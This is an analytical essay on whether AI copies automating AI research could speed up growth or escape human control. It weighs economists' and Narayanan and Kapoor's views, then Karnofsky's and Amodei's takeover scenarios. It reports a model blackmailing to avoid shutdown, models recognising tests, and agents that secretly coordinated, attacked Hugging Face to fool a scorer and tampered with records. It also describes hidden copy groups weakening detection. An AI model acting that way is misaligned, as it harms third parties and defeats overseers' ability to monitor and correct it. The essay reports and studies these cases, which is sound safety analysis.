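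Manufacturers could meanwhile switch to making robots, much as American industry switched to making weapons during the Second World War. The car industry produces more than 60 million vehicles a year, and Shulman calculated that the same weight of machinery would be enough for a billion human-sized robots. This is only a rough guide to what car factories could build, because a good robot costs more per kilogram than a car and its hands are among the hardest parts to make.

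If robots could eventually build more robots, along with power plants and chip factories, the number of human workers would no longer limit growth. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the economy might then double in well under a year, compared with about every 15 years now. As evidence, he said that the best solar panels take less than a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them, and that duckweed can double in a couple of days and some bacteria in 12 hours. These organisms show that complicated physical systems can copy themselves quickly, but a plant grows from a single cell, while making robots would require chip factories with thousands of specialised suppliers.

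Shulman thought it more likely than not that a transformation broadly like this would begin within 20 years. He acknowledged that the vast majority of economists consider even a much smaller increase in growth extremely unlikely. In his experience, many of them were unknowingly assuming that AI would remain unable to do some human jobs, such as management or manual work. But an economist could accept that AI will do every job and still doubt that factories and power plants could multiply so quickly. That doubt does not apply to the first part of the scenario, because AI research could advance rapidly on existing chips long before robots transformed industry.

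### What developers already do and plan

AI companies have started using AI in their own research and have said they want to automate much more of it. According to Chan and colleagues, employees at the leading companies now delegate central parts of their research to teams of AI systems, and some delegate all their coding. Google says it uses AI to some degree in almost all work that involves code, technical design or coming up with research ideas.

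OpenAI announced in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and decide what to study. But Help Net Security, a news site, reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

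Anthropic's figures have risen quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% sixteen months later. In August 2026, AI systems did 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision, up from about 1% roughly half a year earlier.

The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If AI systems write four lines for every line written by a person, their share is 80%, whether the company's research is five times faster or no faster. The 26% figure is more relevant because it covers whole pieces of work, but it depends on how Anthropic divides up the work and what it counts as high-level supervision. Anthropic also says it used its own models to make the ratings. Both companies are measuring themselves and have an incentive to impress investors and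 customers.

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, call such reporting incomplete and uneven. They want governments to consider requiring standard measurements that outside auditors could see. They conclude that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. The companies' figures are good evidence that AI is taking over research tasks, but much weaker evidence that AI progress will start to sustain its own acceleration.

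### What AI researchers think

The interviews by Field and colleagues give the most detailed picture of how AI researchers see the scenario, but the sample was small and selective. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers and four used to. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. Many had already written about AI systems that improve themselves, or were recommended by someone who had thought about the subject.

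Of the 25 people interviewed, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reasons were that it would make every other AI risk worse and that AI would advance faster than people could understand or regulate it. These 20 did not necessarily expect explosive growth. Technical doubts about it came up in 16 of the interviews, with computing power the most commonly mentioned constraint. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could repeatedly improve themselves.

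Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics were more likely to expect major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. In 15 of the interviews, people distinguished between carrying out research and knowing what to research, and they often expected knowing what to research to be harder for AI. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. The student thought AI models would learn to produce typical ideas rather than exceptional ones. A researcher at a frontier developer was more optimistic, expecting that progress would no longer depend on scarce human time once models could reliably judge their own answers.

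The researchers offered explanations for this split. People inside the companies said they had watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another. Academics remembered decades of broken promises about AI, and one said that raising the possibility of an intelligence explosion could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some pointed out that companies have an incentive to exaggerate, and that people who believe strongly in rapid progress often leave universities to join them. Company researchers might be more confident because they have seen better evidence, because the companies attract confident people, or both, and 25 interviews are not enough to determine which.

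A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked researchers whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. In the survey's version, AI systems would do nearly all research and development, and the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer among 299 respondents was a 41–60% chance that the argument was broadly correct, the same as in 2016. The median estimate of the chance that technological progress would accelerate dramatically was 20% within two years of human-level AI and 80% within 30 years.

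## The view that AI would spread slowly, like earlier technologies

Researchers in the large survey typically thought it unlikely that technological progress would accelerate dramatically within two years of human-level AI. One reason to expect a longer wait is that even the most useful inventions have taken decades to change how people work. The best-known argument that AI will follow the same pattern is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

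When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", they are asking people to treat it like other powerful general-purpose technologies and to stop assuming that it will break the usual rules. The word "normal" is confusing because they also apply it to electricity and the internet, and Narayanan put AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* An interviewer for the online magazine Persuasion (2026) objected that anything as big as electricity still sounds fairly abnormal. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

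They don't expect AI research to stall. Interest in their essay surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. They found this strange, because they had argued that AI's effects would be gradual even if its abilities kept improving quickly. If they are right, a million capable copies could appear in a datacenter next year, and most offices, hospitals and factories would still look much the same a few years later.

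### From a better model to a different economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages, which Narayanan illustrates with software. First, researchers improve a model's ability to write code. Companies then build that ability into a product, such as a coding agent that can edit files and run tests. Next, programmers try the product and learn to use it well. Finally, organisations rearrange themselves around it. Companies might stop buying mass-market software, for example, and make their own for each team. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades and hasn't really started, even in software.

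Different things limit the speed of each stage. Research moves fastest where a computer can check the answers, and more slowly where nobody knows how to score them, as with creativity. A product has to be reliable as well as capable. An AI agent that scores 70% on a test might succeed every time at the same 70% of tasks, and a company could safely hand those tasks over. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, and someone would have to check all its work. Narayanan's team measured accuracy and reliability separately in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

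Users also take time to change their habits. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. But barriers like this can disappear quickly. When GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, use of the reasoning models rose dramatically without users having to learn anything.

Institutions are harder to change because many people have to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not replacing it have become obvious. A more intelligent computer would not by itself solve that problem.

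### Forty years to electrify a factory

Thomas Edison's first commercial power station in New York opened in 1882. The economic historian Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. They took roughly two more decades to reach half, and manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

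In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who switched to electricity often replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, so the factory worked much as before. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around a shaft. The new layout often required a new building, and few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still worked. Owners also had to train, hire and manage people differently. Narayanan says the new way of working took 40 years to develop.

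People in the AI industry often call future AI agents "drop-in replacements" for human workers. Narayanan thinks they are repeating the mistake of factory owners who connected new motors to their old shafts. A copy that takes over one employee's job, with the same meetings, forms and approvals, may add as little as those motors did.

An office, however, can reorganise without knocking down walls, and the copies, unlike motors, could help redesign the work. New firms could also organise their work around AI from the start. These differences might shorten the 40 years considerably. But new firms would still have to win customers from old ones, and regulators and courts would have to decide what the copies may do.

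### Why more intelligence might not mean more power

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that many brilliant copies could achieve as much as people imagine, because many of the obstacles lie outside the AI. A new medical treatment often needs clinical trials that involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years. Weather is chaotic, so no intelligence could forecast it precisely a year ahead. Narayanan suspects that a surprising number of tasks are like weather forecasting, in that people already do them nearly as well as possible. Amodei lists similar obstacles but is more hopeful about getting around them.

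Narayanan and Kapoor's second reason concerns human ability. Modern people would seem superintelligent to a visitor from the ancient world, even though their brains are much the same, because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another of those tools. Better AI makes people more capable too, so they compare AI acting alone with people who use AI. They predict, for example, that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting elections and other political events, especially if the people have simple automated tools.

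Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, replied that evolution never selected people for their forecasting scores, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that good forecasting depends on training, data and tools, and that they had never based their claim on biology. Their answer is persuasive for tasks on which nobody could do much better. It is less persuasive for tasks like chess, where they accept that computers are far better than people and where a human partner may have little to add. The strength of their answer depends largely on how many valuable tasks resemble chess, which nobody has counted.

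Some gains could also cancel out. AI makes it easier both to file a lawsuit and to answer one. Narayanan and Kapoor think competition in law and scientific research is so strong that higher productivity often leads to an arms race with little benefit to society.

### How far AI has spread among firms

The share of American businesses telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, about six percentage points a year, half of American firms would be using AI in about 2031. This figure does not measure how much each firm uses AI, so a shop that drafts its adverts with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its back office with AI.

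Many people can use AI without relying on it much. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides, prepared for the World Bank, cite an older estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

Large companies are adopting AI agents faster than smaller ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, which ran online from 4 May to 8 June and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. At organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said they were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Scaling was less common within any single part of the business, with 12% of all respondents reporting it in IT, 10% in software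 engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

Only 37% of respondents reported any effect on operating profit, no higher than the share a year earlier. This is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it does not rule out a faster change later. Companies pay for new tools and retraining before they see most of the benefit, so profits could stay flat for a while even if large gains were coming. The survey also relies on what respondents say about their own employers.

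### More code, but few more releases

Software should be one of the easiest fields for AI to raise output in, because the tools are good, programmers adopted them early, and few regulations limit their use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting site. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison because many were probably using AI privately.

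The table shows how much developers' output grew after they adopted all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of related changes, a pull request is a set of changes submitted for colleagues to review and add to the project, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Output | Level after adoption, compared with before |
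|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. This may be because the new apps are poor or because users need longer to find them, and the data cannot show which.

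Developers chose whether to adopt the tools, so something other than AI could have affected the results. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI and confirmed that the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, which could have benefited more.

Their explanation is that each stage needs human effort that AI cannot easily replace. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, and Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low. Suppose, for illustration, that AI's output A and human effort H matter equally at one stage of the work and that both start at 1. The output of that stage is then

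Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With H fixed, doubling A raises Y by 21%, and making A infinitely large raises it by only 26%. An enormous population of copies would add very little at that stage as long as people had to do the rest. If the copies could do the human part too, H would grow as well and the limit would disappear.

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has reduced the work of building, but earlier studies found that developers spent only 9 to 61% of their time coding. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep making decisions, moving on to harder ones as AI takes over the simpler ones.

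So far, AI has not caused mass layoffs in software. New York State began asking companies that announce large layoffs whether AI was a reason. By late May 2026, only one company had said it was, for 46 of about 25,000 workers, though companies may prefer not to say so. There are also signs of slower hiring. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than they would have expected without AI.

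Evidence from one company is harder to reconcile with this view. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers before and after management issued a "2x" mandate. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, and AI wrote about 90% of them. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this kind of human bottleneck, but the company came to rely more on AI review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Late in the study, the company began letting AI approve some changes automatically.

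Narayanan and Kapoor call poorly supervised AI irresponsible and unusual, and want law and professional norms to keep people accountable. They say their view is as much a prescription as a prediction. The company's experience suggests that some human bottlenecks last only as long as managers tolerate them.

### Signs of faster spread

A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Facebook or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the comparison misleading because a social network is of little use until a user's friends join, and Netflix started with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. They also point out that many of ChatGPT's first users were merely curious, and that it apparently took another year to reach 200 million. But OpenAI now has around a billion customers, so the early enthusiasm did not just fade.

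Programmers have also taken up coding agents quickly. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites Robbes and colleagues, who examined more than 120,000 software repositories and estimated that 22% to 29% were using such agents in February 2026.

Revenue is better evidence of use than sign-ups, because customers are unlikely to keep paying for something they never use. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026), and had passed $40 billion by August 2026 (The Business Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, 2026). That is only a little over 0.1% of annual US economic output, but if it tripled every year, it would pass 10% within four years. Unless this growth slows soon, AI will spread much faster than electricity did.

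Genewein and colleagues give a reason to expect the second. They think that as AI gets cheaper to run, the mental work today's systems can do will become a cheap commodity, even if the best systems stop improving. Any tasks that still needed people would slow down everything else, so companies would have a strong incentive to automate those too. Cheap AI would raise the relative cost of keeping a person in a job that AI could do, though it would not shorten a clinical trial.

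### The developer as its own first customer

An AI developer can put copies to work on its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise, because it already has the models, the chips and employees who know how to use them. Chan and colleagues point out that it can use an improved AI system in its research almost immediately. One company could go through several generations of copies while most other firms were still learning to use the first. Chan and colleagues accept that the outside world might lag behind, and that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, new supply chains and regulatory compliance take time.

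Slow adoption across the economy would not delay every effect of AI, though. Chan and colleagues compare a virus, which spreads by itself, with a vaccine, which people must manufacture, distribute and give to one person at a time. AI could speed up the design of both, but slow adoption would delay only the vaccine.

Narayanan takes AI improving itself seriously, but he thinks the phrase covers very different achievements. A system might try many small changes to its own design and keep the ones that work, as automated tools have done for years. At the other extreme, it might replace the creativity of hundreds of thousands of AI researchers worldwide. He expects AI to improve itself first in ways that are easy to measure, such as speed and efficiency, and thinks creativity will take much longer. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) by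 giving AI agents questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

His more important answer is that success in the laboratory would not remove the obstacles outside it. Faster research would not shorten a clinical trial, rewrite a law or reorganise a hospital, so he sees no technical milestone that would suddenly put everyone out of work. Slow adoption could even slow the research, because developers need money from customers or investors to buy more chips. So far, revenue has grown too quickly for that to be much of a constraint.

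This answer is convincing about most of the economy but much less so about AI itself. A developer could have extremely capable systems years before ordinary firms learn to use them, so people would have less time to prepare than the slow spread of AI suggests. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

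### Forecasts of a later arrival

Other people expect a long wait because they doubt that AI will match people at everything any time soon. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the expert panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. Together, the experts' two answers imply about a 40% chance that it will arrive by 2050.

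The definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so one profession that is hard to automate could delay the date by years. AI systems might be able to do most AI research long before then, and that would be enough for the copies in the thought experiment to start work on their successors. The institute has also cautioned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

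## The view that sheer numbers could put AI beyond human control

In his 2022 post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky concluded that if the copies worked together against people, instead of working for whoever runs them, they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He thought this was possible even if none of them was smarter than a capable human.

Karnofsky put off the question of why AI systems would want to attack humanity. He asked readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people kept building systems that joined forces against humanity, and then he worked out what would follow. A reader could therefore accept his whole argument and still think an attack very unlikely. He thought the conclusion mattered anyway, because very few human possessions could end civilisation if they tried. He wrote that anyone about to build such a thing should have to explain why it wouldn't be dangerous.

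### From a workforce to a rival society

Karnofsky's scenario starts from his estimate that a developer could run several hundred million copies as soon as training ended. Some copies would earn money for more chips, for example by trading in financial markets, while others would make the software more efficient. This would allow more copies to run, until they numbered in the billions and had an economy at least as large as the human one. If the copies then turned on humanity, people would be in much the same position as if another planet full of skilled strangers were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

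His starting figure now looks high. A group of 7 million, Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI, could not overpower everyone else by numbers alone, so the argument depends more on growth than it did in 2022. If the number of copies doubled every 4.5 months, it would grow from 7 million to match the world's working-age population in about three and a half years. More chips would shorten that time. But for much of it, people would still decide how many chips to add and what the copies could do with them.

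Karnofsky gives the speed of AI progress a lot of weight. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), he said he expected AI to go from nearly human-level to very powerful within months or years. He thought AI would be much less frightening without rapid change, and that he would then be tempted to work on something else and let people adapt as problems came up.

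### Why human-level minds would be enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned about a superintelligent AI system with "cognitive superpowers" that could out-plan its opponents, manipulate people and invent decisive weapons. Nobody has observed such a system, so people can reasonably disagree about what it could do. Some doubt that extra intelligence would help much in an unpredictable world.

Karnofsky told Wiblin that people with these doubts could forget about superintelligence. Everyone knows roughly what a good engineer or a successful trader can do, and that many of them can do more than one can. He believed he could make the whole case for being extremely concerned about AI while assuming it would never be smarter than a human. He also reminded listeners that he had a conflict of interest because he was married to the president of Anthropic.

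His approach makes it easier to judge what the AI systems could do, but it doesn't answer all of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections, because a billion ordinary minds would have to wait just as long as one genius for a factory to be built. It also adds a difficulty, because a billion copies would have to cooperate, while a single superintelligent system would not need anyone's agreement.

### What a security adviser would ask

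Amodei makes a similar argument about his country of 50 million geniuses, and suggests five things another state's security adviser should worry about. The country might be hostile. It might follow instructions like a mercenary and help terrorists, or help a dictator or a company seize power. Even if it were peaceful, it might put huge numbers of people out of work, and its inventions might unintentionally destabilise the world. Amodei thinks a competent adviser would probably call the country the most serious national security threat in a century, and possibly ever.

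Amodei gives the country of geniuses a "fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to, so most of his argument is about whether it would. The geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something strange and alien. He rejects the view that AI systems will do only what their developers train them to do, because developers have already seen them deceive people, cheat and attempt blackmail. When Anthropic's researchers told their model Claude that they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch.

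Amodei also rejects the view that powerful AI will inevitably seize control. The argument for it is that power is useful for almost any goal, so a system that learns to pursue many goals will also learn to seek power. He thinks this rests on the false assumption that an AI system single-mindedly pursues one goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models learn a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from their training text, and later training seems to bring out some more than others.

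Amodei worries instead that some of the many odd behaviours AI systems develop could be persistent and destructive. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to eliminate all the other players. He considers none of this inevitable, and thinks humanity's odds are good if people act carefully. His account fills part of the gap that Karnofsky left, but much more would have to happen before millions of copies acted together on one model's strange idea.

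### Whether the copies would cooperate

Copies of one model have had the same training, so they are likely to have similar aims and to predict one another well. They could still want different outcomes. For example, two copies that each want to pass their own test have identical aims but no obvious reason to help each other. They would have a reason if they both wanted the same change in the world, such as more computers for AI systems, because it wouldn't matter which of them brought it about.

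The copies would also have different jobs. A company might use some to write software and others to check it, and the checkers could report a plot. If a million copies knew about the plot and each independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of telling a person, about ten would tell, and the chance that none did would be about 1 in 22,000. But copies of one model would not decide independently. If one saw no reason to speak up, others in the same position would probably see none either, so the chance that all of them stayed silent could be far higher.

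Karnofsky says little about how the copies would coordinate, beyond suggesting that they could email one another. He acknowledges that several companies and governments would have AI systems, which might keep each other in check as rival countries do. But he argues that this wouldn't help if AI systems in general had different goals from people and were willing to work together. That is true, but people disagree about whether AI systems would be willing to.

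Amodei answers more convincingly that companies train their AI systems in similar ways, so the same fault could appear in all of them, and that most systems might even derive from a few underlying models. This is a good reason not to rely on one company's AI to catch another's mistakes, but a weaker reason to expect AI systems to form an alliance, because two models with the same fault could still be working for different owners and pursuing different goals.

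Large numbers of AI copies could also help people. Karnofsky told Wiblin that human-level copies might do thousands of years' worth of AI safety research in a few months, provided they were not already able and willing to sabotage it. Safe AI systems could then outnumber dangerous ones and keep them in check, as law-abiding people do with criminals. Amodei is less sure that outnumbering them would be enough. Some weapons make attack much easier than defense, and a few hostile copies might do enormous damage before the others could stop them.

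### Shutdown, bodies and warning signs

Karnofsky accepts that switching off the computers would make a rebellion harder for the copies, especially if people realised early what was happening and most of the servers were in a few places. But he expects the copies to behave well until they have a real chance of winning, much as people who want a revolution usually avoid hopeless attacks. By then, businesses and armies might rely on them and be reluctant to turn them off. Some copies might also have human allies who owned computers on their behalf, or might have found ways to hide their activity on a company's own machines.

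Karnofsky thinks keeping the population small would not remove the danger. If human-level AI existed but used only a tiny share of the world's computers, one escaped copy could find plenty of machines to copy itself onto. He borrows Shulman's image of dry tinder waiting for a spark. However, nearly all of those machines have owners, who would probably notice if many of their computers started doing someone else's work.

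The copies would have no bodies, but they could pay or persuade people to act for them, and they could operate robots and other machines. Amodei points out that people already do a lot for people they have never met. This convincingly explains how AI systems could gain influence. Surviving without people would be much harder, because workers build the chips, repair the power lines and replace the broken servers. Until robots could do all of that, copies that wiped out humanity would themselves soon stop running. The copies might still be able to control people, which Karnofsky would also count as a defeat for humanity.

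Karnofsky expects some warning signs, such as AI systems caught stealing or lying, but doubts that people would act on them in time. Civil wars also have warning signs, yet fighting can break out suddenly once enough people see that others will join in. Testing each model before release might not help either. Amodei reports that one of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could recognise that some of the company's tests were tests. When researchers altered another model's internal workings so that it believed it was not being tested, it behaved worse.

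Karnofsky's 2036 scenario also leaves out much of what would be happening by then. A company that suddenly had hundreds of millions of new workers would have to decide what each should do and stop them from getting in each other's way. That might be manageable for drones that all do the same job, but would be much harder for researchers. The researchers' inventions might also take years to earn any money, though investors might pay for promising ones in advance.

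Governments would probably not leave a workforce of AI copies to a private company. They might put it to military use and house it in heavily protected sites. That could keep the copies from earning money and multiplying as Karnofsky describes, but it would also give them computers that are very hard to attack or shut down, which he thinks a rebellion would need.

### If the copies obey

Copies that did exactly what they were told could be dangerous too. Karnofsky strongly disagrees that everything will be fine once AI systems do what humans want. Progress could be so fast that whoever was ahead, or least cautious, might end up with enormous power, and he sees no reason to assume that a leader with terrible values would become kinder after getting it.

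Even a dictator currently needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to collect taxes and police officers to make arrests. Any of them can refuse, leak the plan or work slowly, and a coup can fail if enough of them do. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could, in the longer run, reduce the human support needed to seize or keep power. If AI copies did these jobs and obeyed one small group, that group would no longer have to persuade thousands of people to cooperate.

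This danger requires much less of the copies than a rebellion does. They would not need their own aims or a secret way to coordinate, because the people in charge would set their aims and coordinate them. They also would not need to outnumber humanity, since a few million loyal copies working as officials, analysts and programmers could make a great difference inside one country. The computing power for that many may already exist.

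Chan and colleagues point out that part of the danger could come before a state had automated much of its work. For example, people with privileged or secret access to the best AI systems could use them to persuade important decision-makers. Laws, courts and rival branches of government restrain power only if nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else.

If governments adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people will have years to notice and object before a state can run without them. Chan and colleagues add that checks on power would be more likely to survive if many groups had capable AI. Developers could also train the copies to refuse illegal orders, as a good soldier should. But the copies would then have to judge for themselves which of their owners' orders to refuse, which is risky if their judgement might be faulty.

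### The Hugging Face incident

The nearest real case of many copies acting together happened in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents to test how well they could hack software. Each was meant to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI described this as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without permission.

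OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Cotra had also written the report that Karnofsky took his figures from in 2022. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

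Many of the agents had unintentionally been given tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. The investigators concluded that most agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined in because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

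Wijk and colleagues found that agents often risked failing their own task to get information for the others. OpenAI had given each agent its own task to pass, so an agent that cared only about its own result should have let others take the risk. Some needed persuading. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one that reasoned, "We should obey collective", then tried to delay before apparently agreeing to an experiment that would make it fail. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and many of the recipients passed parts of the work on to others.

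The incident is good evidence that large numbers of copies can organise themselves without being asked. During the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on their shared message board quickly joined in, though they did not always work together well and sometimes came into conflict. Wijk and colleagues also mention an agent that recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain situations, which may explain some of their willingness to help, but the investigators did not have the chance to look into this. The incident also does not show whether copies from rival companies would cooperate, because all of these agents came from OpenAI.

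It is much weaker evidence for the other half of Karnofsky's premise, that the copies would turn against people. These agents were trying to pass a test. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they put a lot of effort into misleading the scorer and tampering with records of their actions. There was also no sign that they were trying to earn money or multiply, as the copies do in Karnofsky's scenario.

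The incident does support his doubts about early warning. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's agents had been breaking into systems for two months without anyone realising. But people eventually found out, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI then slowed some of its research and strengthened its monitoring. The agents could still be stopped, and the attack on Hugging Face had already lost momentum when many of their runs ended.

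The findings about motive are less certain than they may sound. OpenAI limited the investigation mostly to one week of activity and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. The three investigators had far too much material to read in their six days at OpenAI's offices, so they gave most of it to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had joined the attack. These copies often accepted the agents' accounts too readily, so the report may make the agents' reasons sound better than they were. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have.

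Even so, the incident alarmed Cotra. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she compares it with the kind of cheating AI systems were known for six months earlier, which usually involved one agent tampering with a test or looking up the answers. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from that cheating to a complete AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. That group could recruit newer and more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. Eventually it might control the company's AI development, at a time when governments and armies had come to depend on the results.

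This would be easier for the copies than the takeover Karnofsky described, because at first they would only have to outwit one company. Their goals would still have to change. One reader of Cotra's essay suggested that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks, and had found that communicating and hiding information helped. If so, they might have had no reason to keep cooperating after the test. But they had also helped one another when it did nothing for their own scores, which is harder to explain by determination to pass alone.

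## Whether more AI researchers would keep speeding up AI progress

Karnofsky's takeover scenario and the prediction of a century of progress in a decade both depend on the copies continuing to multiply. That growth could slow if better software became too hard to find. AI researchers have already made some of the easiest gains, such as deleting duplicate text from the web pages that models learn from, and those gains can be made only once. Several groups have tried to fill the gap in Shulman's 2008 equation by measuring how much software improves as research accumulates. Most of their central estimates imply that progress would accelerate, but the uncertainty is so large that it could also fade out.

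### The standard model

Most of this work adapts a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. A doubles when a developer can get the same result with half the computation. E is research effort, counted in human researchers or researcher-equivalents.

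The exponent λ (lambda) describes the effect of adding researchers who all work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling their number doubles the speed of progress. If λ is ½, doubling their number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the improvement as a proportion of what already exists:

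growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

More research effort raises the growth rate, and past progress lowers it. A fixed number of human researchers would therefore make slower and slower progress in percentage terms. Fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers to keep the same pace.

Once AI systems do all the research, however, the amount of effort depends on the quality of the software. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many copies, so

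E = kA

where k is a constant that depends on the number of chips. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

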